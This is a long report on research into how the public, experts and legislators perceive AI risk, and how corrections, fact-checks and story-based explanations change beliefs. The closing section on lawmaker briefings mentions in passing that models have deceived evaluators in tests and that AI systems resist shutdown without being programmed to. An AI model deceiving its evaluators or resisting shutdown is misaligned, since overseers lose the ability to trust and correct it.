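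Lennart Sjöberg criticised explanations of this kind. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in research on hazards such as nuclear waste, he found that attitudes and moral values influenced perceived risk more than cognitive factors did. A person who thinks it is wrong to leave nuclear waste for later generations may call the waste risky partly for that reason.

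The 81.8% figure is also less impressive than it looks because it describes averages, which remove most of the disagreement between individuals. The method can predict which hazards people consider riskier on average without explaining why one person fears a hazard and another doesn't. And when people say they dread something, they may only be repeating that it seems risky.

AI's position on these scales depends on what people mean by "AI". Users choose to open a chatbot, but most people would have no say in whether a company's frontier model exposed them to a catastrophe. A faulty self-driving car might kill one person, whereas loss of control over AI systems could kill a great many at once. A single rating for "artificial intelligence" mixes these hazards, as the general opinion polls do.

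Judged by dread and novelty alone, an AI catastrophe should be among the most frightening risks, because it would be new, involuntary, hard to control and deadly. Yet in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, only a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. One likely reason is that many people don't believe the hazard is real. Opponents of nuclear power don't have to persuade anyone that reactors exist or can fail, but those who warn about AI first have to convince people that a system able to escape human control is possible.

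The older technologies also frightened people for different reasons. Dong and colleagues write that people fear nuclear power because accidents and misuse could be catastrophic, while protests against genetically modified food reflect concerns about safety and a lack of understanding. Fears about 5G mobile networks concern privacy, autonomy and data security. AI raises versions of all these worries, which may be why people who fear AI often disagree about what to do.

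People use the internet every day without seeing how it works. In a study of cloud computing that Brauner and colleagues describe, experts understood the risks to data in more detail, while members of the public were more likely to feel a general dread of an abstract threat. Experts and the public agree more often about hurricanes, especially in high-risk places, where people can check their beliefs against experience. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so neither experts nor the public can check their beliefs about one in that way.

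### How experts and the public weigh risks and benefits

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. These ranged from AI that "promotes innovation" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on six-point scales. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them overall.

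The researchers also estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit contributed to people's overall judgement of a development. The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third. The experts were more favourable both because they saw less risk and because they gave less weight to the risk they did see.

The difference in weights is largely a difference in values, so it doesn't show that the public is mistaken. The difference in perceived risk is harder to interpret. Experts know more about the technology, but they may also view it favorably because they chose to work on it. A six-point scale can't resolve this for catastrophic risk, because the ratings for a serious nuisance and the death of millions can be only a few points apart.

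Knowing more about AI does not always make people less worried about it. Brauner and colleagues review one earlier study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI, and another in which familiarity with AI increased trust in it. The first result fits poorly with the deficit model, the view that the public rejects expert conclusions mainly because it lacks information.

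### Machines in human roles

Dong and colleagues think AI provokes a kind of fear that nuclear power and genetically modified food do not. AI can take over roles that once belonged only to people, so people judge it by the standards they apply to one another. For example, patients who care very much whether a doctor is sincere may expect sincerity from an AI doctor too.

They tested this idea on 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. Participants first rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have the same traits. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

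People feared AI less when they thought it could meet more of a job's requirements. In every country, AI judges were the most or second-most feared. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53).

How well AI seemed to match the traits a job calls for explained about 40% of the variation in fear when the researchers compared averages for each job in each country. Among individuals, it explained only 0.4%, and each additional trait that AI seemed able to match was associated with a drop in fear of about one point out of 100. The theory therefore helps predict which jobs will cause alarm in which countries, but explains very little about why a particular person is afraid. It also underestimated the fear of AI judges, and the pattern it predicted did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey.

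The survey had no questions about nuclear reactors or genetically modified food, so the contrast with older technologies remains an argument rather than a finding. It also had none about catastrophe. People can dread an AI judge without ever thinking about extinction, and an AI system that seemed warm, fair and sincere could still be dangerous.

The researchers also asked participants how afraid they thought other people in their country were. These guesses could be checked, and in every country more than half were too high. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, offering some participants a reward for accurate guesses made no significant difference.

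## How a correction changes a belief and how long it lasts

Rewarding people for accuracy did little to correct their guesses about each other's fears. Telling people the right answer usually does correct a false belief, but the improvement can disappear within weeks.

### Why a false claim survives its correction

A correction, or debunking, comes after a false claim and shows that it is false. People often keep reasoning from the claim even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint or gas for the fire. They did so less when the reports also pointed to another cause, such as arson.

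One theory is that people build a mental model of an event, in which the false claim explains something else they know. A bare retraction removes the cause and leaves a gap, which people fill with what they remember. An alternative explanation works better because it fills the gap. Memory may also play a part, because people tend to mistake familiarity for truth, and a claim they have heard many times can still feel familiar after they forget the correction. An alternative explanation doesn't prevent that forgetting.

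Suppose somebody believes that SB 1047 would have sent developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse. That belief explains to them why so many start-up founders opposed the bill, so if they hear only that it's false, the founders' opposition will seem odd. A better correction would add that the bill once had a perjury clause, which covered only deliberate lies. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database needs to hear how it actually produces them.

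Prebunking, or inoculation, warns people about a false claim and refutes it before they encounter it. They then have a reason to doubt the claim from the start, and no mistaken mental model to correct afterwards. A prebunk can also warn about a misleading technique, such as quoting an old draft of a bill, to prepare people for claims nobody has made yet. The drawback is that someone has to predict correctly what people will hear.

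### The backfire effect and a test in 16 countries

Many studies find that corrections work less well on people who agree with the false claim or support the politician who made it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some corrections had backfired. People whose politics made a false claim attractive believed it more strongly after reading that it was false. If this were common, correcting people about AI could do more harm than good. But later studies, including Nyhan's own, failed to reproduce the effect, according to *When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024).

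Van Erkel and colleagues ran an experiment in 16 European countries in spring 2022, with 13,347 people in the main analysis. Participants read an invented news article in which a radical right party from their country claimed that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020, when they had actually fallen slightly. Most participants then read a fact-check that cited the official statistics, while a control group did not. Everyone estimated how asylum requests had changed, on a scale from 1 (strongly decreased) to 5 (strongly increased).

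The fact-check lowered the average answer by 1.29 points and worked in every country. The drop was 1.40 points among people who said they would never vote for the party and still 1.04 points among its firmest supporters. Naming the party in the fact-check made no difference, even among its supporters.

These are large effects, but the conditions were favourable. Participants read the false claim, the correction and the question in one sitting, and the question tested exactly the fact the correction had supplied. Some may have repeated what they had just read without much thought.

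### What was left after two weeks

In *Correcting campaign misinformation*, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks of a claim that people had been hearing for some time. During Britain's 2017 election campaign, they asked voters whether an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service (NHS) under "unprecedented pressure". Three randomly chosen groups then read a fact-check, which the researchers attributed to an independent organisation, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. A control group answered the question again without reading a fact-check. Of the 2,523 participants, 1,841 also answered it in a second survey after the election.

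The fact-check included an alternative explanation. According to it, EU immigration cost the NHS £160 million a year, new technology and better care had added ten times as much, and inflation and rising wages had added eighteen times as much. The table shows how far each version moved people towards the right answer on a five-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Named source of the fact-check | Straight afterwards | About 16 days later |
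|---|---|---|
| Independent organisation | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| *The Guardian* | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| *The Daily Telegraph* | 0.30 | 0.06 |

None of the later figures differs reliably from zero. Horvath and colleagues think people returned to their old beliefs over time, which fits the memory explanation. But the campaign was still running, and some participants probably heard the claim again before the second survey. Either way, a correction that followed the usual advice had no detectable effect after about two weeks.

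The correction again showed no sign of backfiring, even among people who strongly believed the claim. The immediate effects were much smaller than in the 16-country experiment, probably because participants already had a view about immigration and the NHS. The claim was also harder to refute because EU immigration did add to the NHS's costs, and the fact-check disputed only how much that mattered. Several claims about SB 1047 were of this kind.

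### Gentler and shorter corrections

A fact-check has to mention the false claim, which may make the claim more familiar. Some journalists therefore recommend the "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two layers of accurate information. *Beyond Belief Correction* (Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) tested this format on 752 Dutch people. The false claim was that the order in which people eat the foods in a meal affects their weight, however many calories they consume. One group read a truth sandwich, four groups read different versions of a classic fact-check that opened with the claim, and one group read no fact-check.

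The truth sandwich did not reduce belief. Its readers rated the claim 0.16 points more credible on a five-point scale than people who had read nothing, a difference that could be chance. All four classic versions lowered the rating, by between 0.05 and 0.39 points, but only the largest drop was clearly more than chance. Tulin and colleagues recommend the classic format for correcting beliefs, though their evidence supports this only weakly. Truth sandwich readers did view the fact-checkers' intentions more favorably than readers of three of the classic versions. That could matter for a subject like AI, where people suspect each other's motives, but the researchers didn't test whether it made later corrections more effective.

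Many corrections appear in social media replies, which leave little room for an alternative explanation. For *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025), Altay, Andı and colleagues showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Some participants saw a short comment from another user under each of four false posts, saying that the post was wrong. Others saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

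On a four-point scale, the corrective comments reduced belief in the false posts by 0.01 to 0.16 points. Only the drop in India from comments with a link was statistically significant. Across the three countries, comments with a link were not reliably more effective than those without, though participants saw only a preview of the fact-check and couldn't open it. British participants barely believed the false posts to begin with, so a correction could not lower their belief much. Replying "not true" to a post about killer robots would probably have an effect of about this size.

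### From belief to policy

A correction can change what people believe without changing what they feel or want. A person might learn that SB 1047 never threatened honest developers with prison (a belief) but still distrust the politicians behind it (an attitude) and oppose it because of its cost (a policy preference). In 2016, Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's speeches made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. Altay and colleagues also warn that correcting a belief may not change attitudes or behaviour.

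A correction hasn't necessarily failed if people still oppose the bill afterward. Someone who opposed it for several reasons, one of them false, could reasonably go on opposing it for the others. A campaigner who judges a correction by how many people change sides is measuring persuasion rather than whether people still believe the false claim.

None of these four experiments concerned AI. The nearest equivalent is a preregistered experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The experiment dealt with automation and jobs and did not cover catastrophic risk.

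### What people knew about AI, and what moved them

Battiston and colleagues first asked respondents factual questions, offering a small payment for a right answer. About 12% came within five of the correct number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. When asked how systems like ChatGPT work, 24% correctly answered that these systems predict patterns. The wrong answers were that these systems follow an elaborate set of rules and that they have become intelligent by replicating the human brain. Random guessing among the three answers would have given about 33% correct, so many people must have found a wrong answer more convincing.

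Two-thirds of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and about a quarter thought AI would increase it. The majority view is a disputed forecast rather than a misconception, though the researchers call it "overly pessimistic".

Respondents were then randomly assigned to read one of three short statements by an invented politician, or none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and most of the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue.

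The table compares the readers of each statement with people who read none, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gave a pro-market reason | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Was willing to sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

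Of respondents given no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so even the pessimistic statement changed overall opinion only a little. Preferences for particular policies followed the statements less closely. For example, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

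The speeches mostly influenced people who had started out with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. This is the opposite of a backfire effect, although the speeches were political rhetoric and did not correct any misconceptions.

The experiment cannot show whether the speeches changed what people believed about AI, because the researchers asked about knowledge and the number of jobs only beforehand. Afterwards, they asked respondents how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to technology, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Policy views therefore changed without a detectable change in the only belief about AI's effects that the researchers measured afterwards.

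The change in policy views did not last either. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. Because this was only about a quarter of the original sample, they could have missed a small remaining effect. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also drawn people's attention to other issues. Battiston and colleagues add that the effects of rhetoric tend to fade faster than those of information, so a factual correction might have lasted longer.

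### What this means for the deficit model

Respondents' views on AI policy did not rest only on technical knowledge. A few paragraphs with no data and no explanation of the technology were enough to shift those views, and people who knew little about AI and automation did not respond to the speeches significantly differently from everyone else. Most respondents didn't know how AI works, and most wanted politicians to step in, but the survey doesn't show that one caused the other. It therefore doesn't establish the deficit model, which blames public disagreement with experts on a lack of information.

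This is evidence against a simple version of the model, in which teaching people how a language model works would bring their policy views into line with experts' views. It isn't a direct test, because nobody received the missing facts. To test the model directly, researchers would have to explain the technology to a random half of their participants, then measure knowledge, beliefs about risk and policy preferences, and do so again some weeks later. Chen and colleagues did part of this with their video on how language models work, but they did not ask about catastrophe or regulation.

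It is also unclear which policy views better information should produce. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, so a company that paid for public education in the hope of reducing support for regulation might not get that result.

### Who should do the correcting

AI companies know the most about their own models, but they profit from what people believe about those models. A company has an obvious reason to say its models are under control. A company that warns of catastrophe may seem to be advertising how powerful its products are, or asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Either statement could be true, but most Americans have little confidence in these companies and would have reason to want to hear it from someone else.

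The best messenger depends on the audience. In the 16-country experiment, half of the fact-checks were attributed to the national public broadcaster and half to EuroFacts, an invented independent organisation. On average they worked equally well. But the independent fact-check worked better among people with little trust in the broadcaster, and the broadcaster's worked slightly better among the 11% who trusted it completely. In the British study, people who had voted to leave the EU tended to resist the correction when it came from *The Guardian* and accepted the same text from *The Daily Telegraph*. By analogy, people who fear AI might accept a correction more readily from a safety researcher than from an investor, and opponents of regulation might listen to an investor who had read the bill.

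Chatbots may also be able to correct misconceptions, because they can answer each person's particular objections, however many there are. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The British correction faded much sooner, so addressing someone's own reasons in conversation may have a more lasting effect than a standard text.

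But a chatbot is also a product of an AI company, and people can learn to distrust it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one of these misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence.

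Before the conversation, one group read nothing and a second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A fourth read the same statement and true information linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians.

| Warning before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
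|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Data biased against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9 to 35) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16 to 40) |

The general warning made no detectable difference. In the group that read no warning, 34.4% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. People who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. The warnings worked rather like a prebunk against the chatbot, and they made people resist arguments that most economists would accept. Someone could use the same method to protect a false belief.

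Even so, the chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its effect after the strongest warning. The deficit model is right that many people change their minds when someone gives them information and answers their objections, but it leaves out that they also consider who is speaking.

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so their experiment doesn't show how long any change lasted. One of their six misconceptions, that a government in financial difficulty should cut spending as a household must, is also partly a value judgement.

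None of the experiments described here tried to correct a belief about catastrophic risk from AI or about a frontier AI law. That gap matters most for chatbots, because ChatGPT's maker has no obvious stake in what people think about rent control but a large one in whether they think its models are dangerous or its industry needs regulating. A warning about that conflict of interest would be fair, and it might reduce the chatbot's effect by more than 28%.

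## Stories compared with technical explanation

Nearly all the corrections in those experiments were plain statements of fact. Teachers and science communicators often recommend telling a story instead, and AI seems well suited to stories because few people want to read about training and weights.

A narrative correction gives the right information as a story, with characters and a sequence of events. A technical correction states facts, mechanisms or expert information without a story. To compare them fairly, researchers have to put the same facts in both. If a story full of new information worked better than a bare "this is false", they couldn't tell whether the story format or the extra information was responsible.

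### Why either format might work better

*You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) reviews why stories might have an advantage. Readers absorbed in a story picture the events and respond to the characters' feelings, which may help them take in the information. They also tend to argue back less, because arguing would interrupt a story they are enjoying. The order of events may help them remember what they read, which would be valuable because the British fact-check on EU migrants had lost its effect after about two weeks. Outside a laboratory, a story may also attract people who would never open a fact sheet.

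Characters and plot can distract readers from the point. Ecker and colleagues cite three experiments in which turning a factual text into a story never improved readers' comprehension and twice made it worse. In another study, readers were better at connecting new information with what they already knew when the text was not a story. Reviews that pool many studies of persuasion disagree. One from 2015 found that stories had more effect on people's intentions, while statistics had more effect on their attitudes and beliefs.

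Another possible advantage of technical explanation is that a mechanism applies to cases nobody has described. Someone who understands that a language model writes likely words can work out that it might invent a medical study as easily as a court case. A story is about one case, and readers have to decide for themselves what it has in common with others. However, an explanation helps only readers who can follow it.

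### Three experiments with matched corrections

Ecker and colleagues tested the two formats on 2,279 US adults in three preregistered experiments. They wrote each correction in both formats, with the same key facts and similar length and reading difficulty. In a pilot study, people rated the narrative versions as more vivid and more like stories, but roughly as informative and understandable as the other versions. In the main experiments, every participant read corrections in both formats. About half answered questions after a minute, and the rest two days later.

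The first experiment used invented news reports. In one, an article blamed a wildfire on arson, and a second article corrected this. The technical correction said that a rotten power pole had fallen and its line had melted on the ground, starting the fire. In the narrative correction, a fire chief inspected the scene, found the pole, noticed the rot and worked out what had happened. Participants then rated statements that relied on the false claim, such as one saying that "Devastating wildfire intentionally lit" would suit the report as a headline. Both formats greatly reduced reliance on the false claim, and neither did better, though a small continued influence effect remained.

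News reports are already stories, which might have made the technical corrections easier to absorb. The second experiment therefore used common myths, such as the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. The technical correction set out the evidence that a bacterium is the main cause and mentioned that the discovery had won a Nobel Prize. The narrative correction described how a scientist drank a broth containing the bacterium to prove his hypothesis. Few corrections have such a strong story available, but across the four myths, the narrative versions had no clear advantage.

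The third experiment tested whether stories help when people don't want to believe the correction. Ecker and colleagues recruited only conservatives and corrected two claims they expected this group to find appealing: that everyone should eat red meat, and that the children of gay parents have more mental health problems. The narrative corrections were personal accounts, such as one by a meat lover whose daughter had pleaded with them to eat less meat. Beliefs changed less than in the second experiment, and stories again had no advantage.

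The table gives a Bayes factor for each comparison, which is how many times more probable the results are if the format makes no difference than if it does. Researchers usually call a factor above 10 strong evidence. The first row uses answers to the reasoning questions, and the other two use how much people's ratings of the false claims changed.

| False claims | Participants | Bayes factor, after a minute | Bayes factor, after two days |
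|---|---|---|---|
| Invented news events | 770 | 12.3 | 17.8 |
| Common myths | 776 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Claims that appeal to conservatives | 733 | 9.4 | 16.3 |

The reasoning questions in the second and third experiments gave less consistent results. In the second, stories did slightly better when the researchers combined both time points. In the third, technical corrections did slightly better after two days. Ecker and colleagues give this last result little weight because people in the pilot study had found those technical corrections a little more informative.

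These are the best experiments on the question, but they don't answer everything a campaigner would want to know. The researchers paid people to read the material, so they could test whether a story works better once someone is reading it, but not whether more people would choose to read it. The two-day delay was also short, and the topics were not very emotional. Ecker and colleagues cite a review that found stories persuade better when the message concerns something like a severe threat to a person's health. A catastrophe caused by AI would be a severe threat, so the result might not hold for corrections about it.

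### Numbers, prebunks and satire

Studies of related formats give stories little more support, though each is a weaker test. Tsang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental study of the effectiveness of fact checks*, showed 511 people in Hong Kong the same news article and then a correction that used either numerical or narrative evidence. Among people who disagreed with the article, the numerical evidence discredited it more. These people were presumably the easiest to convince that the article was wrong. A statistic and an anecdote are also different pieces of evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling a story.

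Tsang and colleagues also varied the verdict, labeling the article "half false" or "entirely false" or giving no verdict. They found some signs of a backfire effect among people whose views the article contradicted, and the "half false" verdict seemed to reduce it. When an early draft of an AI bill partly supports a claim about the bill, the main reason not to label the claim "entirely false" is that the label is inaccurate, but a possible backfire effect is another.

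Stories have not done better as prebunks either. In *Comparing the efficacy of narrative and didactic inoculation*, Zhang and Schmierbach ran an experiment with 296 US adults to test warnings about fake experts who deny that people cause climate change. One group read about a character who spotted the deception, another read about a character who fell for it, a third read a plain explanation of how to recognise fake experts, and a fourth read something irrelevant. Everyone then saw a petition, supposedly from climate scientists, that denied human-caused climate change.

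The three prebunks did not differ in their effect on belief in the false claims or on willingness to share the petition. But none of them worked detectably better than the irrelevant text, and the sample was small, so the experiment can't show which format protects people best. The plain explanation made misinformation seem more threatening than the story about the successful character did, the opposite of what Zhang and Schmierbach had predicted. Participants' prior concern about climate change made far more difference than anything they read.

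In *Fighting Lies with Facts or Humor* (2023), an experiment with 849 people, satirical and regular fact-checks were equally effective at reducing agreement with false claims about crime rates. The regular fact-check worked particularly well on people who already agreed with it, while the satirical one worked on everyone. However, satire increased hostility between political camps among people who agreed with the fact-check. A comedian could probably correct the belief that all AI researchers expect doom, or that none of them is worried, but the audience might then think less of people who had held that belief.

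### One correction written both ways

The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is common enough to make a useful example. Here is a technical correction:

> A chatbot runs on a model that learned from a huge amount of text. During training, software repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next word. The weights hold patterns from the text, not a database of answers to look up. When someone asks a question, the model builds a reply one word at a time, mostly from words that are likely to come next. It can therefore recommend a book that doesn't exist as confidently as a real one. Some chatbots can also search the web, but the model still writes the reply and can still get it wrong.

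And here are the same facts as a story with invented characters:

> Maria asked a chatbot for a book about her town. It recommended one so confidently that she assumed it had looked the title up in a database. She searched the library for an hour before realising the book didn't exist. Her friend Tom, a programmer, told her that the model had no list of questions and answers. It had learned patterns from a huge amount of text as software repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside it, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next word. It had built her reply one word at a time, mostly from words that were likely to come next. Maria wondered whether a chatbot that searched the web would be safer. Tom said the model would still write the reply and could get it wrong.

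Both versions replace the database explanation with another account of where the answers come from. If Ecker and colleagues' results apply here, both should weaken the false belief about equally.

Readers may find the technical version easier to apply to other cases. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, and somebody asks whether the company could fix this by deleting the wrong entry. A reader of the technical version can use its general description to work out that there is no entry to delete. Maria's story contains the same fact, but readers have to separate it from the details about the library and the missing book, and some may remember only that chatbots are unreliable about books.

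The story has the advantage of showing somebody act on the false belief and waste an hour. A reader might learn from it to check a chatbot's recommendation before relying on it, a lesson the technical version doesn't state. Differences like this make it hard to match two versions exactly, because a sequence of events nearly always adds some facts.

Nobody has tested these two texts. Ecker and colleagues asked questions close to the claims they had corrected, such as whether people with stomach ulcers should avoid stress. A test of what people can infer would include questions about new cases, such as the wrong dose, and repeat them some weeks later.

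Neither version mentions AI agents, so neither would help readers understand the break-in at Hugging Face. Anyone using either text to prepare people for a debate about frontier AI would have to add a sentence about agents. In public, they should also replace Maria with a real person, because an invented case is not evidence that the problem exists.

### What state legislators clicked on

Legislators have less time to read than the people in these experiments, and they aren't paid to finish a fact-check. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and test which kind of message would get legislators' attention (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

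Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and society. Schiff and Schiff mention a story about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error.

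All the emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register, or attended. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective, since the gap was too small to count as a real difference.

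These percentages are increases relative to the control group. If 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with stories. Both kinds of content attracted more offices than a description of the sender did, but an increase of a third can still leave most offices uninterested.

Whether the emails emphasized competition or ethics made no difference, whichever party the legislators belonged to. Offices in states with well-resourced, full-time legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. The difference in resources is a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators by email, because poorly resourced legislatures probably need the information most and are the least likely to open it.

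The experiment partly fills the gap that Ecker and colleagues left, because these offices were free to ignore the emails. Stories had no clear lead, which suggests that they aren't much better at attracting attention, at least in a subject line and a few paragraphs sent to busy professionals. However, the emails' content was not matched as closely as Ecker and colleagues' corrections, and the public might respond differently.

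The clicks do not show that legislators corrected any false beliefs. The emails did not target a particular false claim, and the researchers did not test what legislators knew before or after. An assistant may have clicked instead of the legislator. A legislator might also click on a story about a wrongful arrest because they already oppose face recognition, or because they want to know what its opponents will argue. Someone who thinks the EU AI Act bans frontier models could read the fact sheet, attend the webinar and still think so.

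The emails also predate ChatGPT by about a year, and the examples concerned face recognition and international rivalry. They show that legislators will give a story about AI as much attention as a fact sheet, which is useful to know when requesting a meeting. The emails don't show what the legislators would have learned in that meeting.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, comes closer to measuring this. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive research on pending bills and studied how it affected their support. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he described meeting about 75 legislators in a southern state, with briefings prepared on 16 bills. Support for a bill is much closer to a legislator's actual decision than a click is, though it isn't a belief about the bill's contents either. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment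 on frontier AI.

### How well informed officials feel

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Across both surveys, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make a decision about AI, and 30% said they would. Most didn't expect to have to make one in the next few years.

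Those figures are now old, and they measure confidence rather than knowledge. The officials had opinions despite their lack of confidence. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

Hatz and colleagues found that the parties differed more over policy than over what AI would do, so correcting beliefs about AI's effects probably won't get them to agree on regulation.

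*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found a similar pattern in a survey of state legislators. Of the 7,355 legislators invited in December 2021, 129 responded. Because fewer than 2% took part, the results may mostly describe legislators who were interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Of those who answered, 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that they won't be too difficult to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) hardly differed on this, but 67% of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

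Legislators' preferences about whom to learn from on AI policy also differed by party. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and Democrats gave more weight to international bodies. Both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions, and third on security and economic competition. Academics may therefore be the best people to correct legislators' misconceptions when the audience includes both parties.

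Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Many of them evidently took hiring experts to mean a larger government, though the proposal may seem neutral to someone who wants better-informed officials.

Framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasize, mattered in the bills that Jacobson and colleagues examined. In 2019 Idaho's legislators debated software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters of a bill to regulate the software first argued that it could be racially biased, and an opponent denied that it was. Supporters then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. After supporters removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The evidence about bias hadn't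 changed, but supporters had found a fact that legislators could accept without taking sides in an older argument about race.

Colorado is a weaker example. In 2021 its legislature passed a bill on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, after hearings with no academic witnesses. A year later, a bill to restrict face recognition had the support of six academics and won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but two votes can't establish that, because the bills dealt with different subjects and had different opponents.

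### Who informs the states

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had asked a committee to study AI, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, which they often mentioned only briefly and without specifics.

The committees were not necessarily mistaken. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports with a list of risks drawn from academic research, much of it from their own field, and a committee can reasonably have other priorities. But a legislator who learned about AI only from a report that mentions a risk in passing would struggle to recognise a false statement that exaggerates or understates that risk.

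In Washington, congressional staff do much of the work. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staff increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. These staff have few beliefs to correct and are likely to depend heavily on whoever briefs them first.

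### What happens when campaigners brief lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed accounts of such briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

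Some parliamentarians assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. This is a misconception, since evaluators have observed models deceiving them in tests without needing to show that the models were conscious. Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. That is a forecast about how boards behave, and García Martínez sensibly responded by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

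By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. Their surprise suggests that they had pictured AI as software that follows instructions written by engineers.

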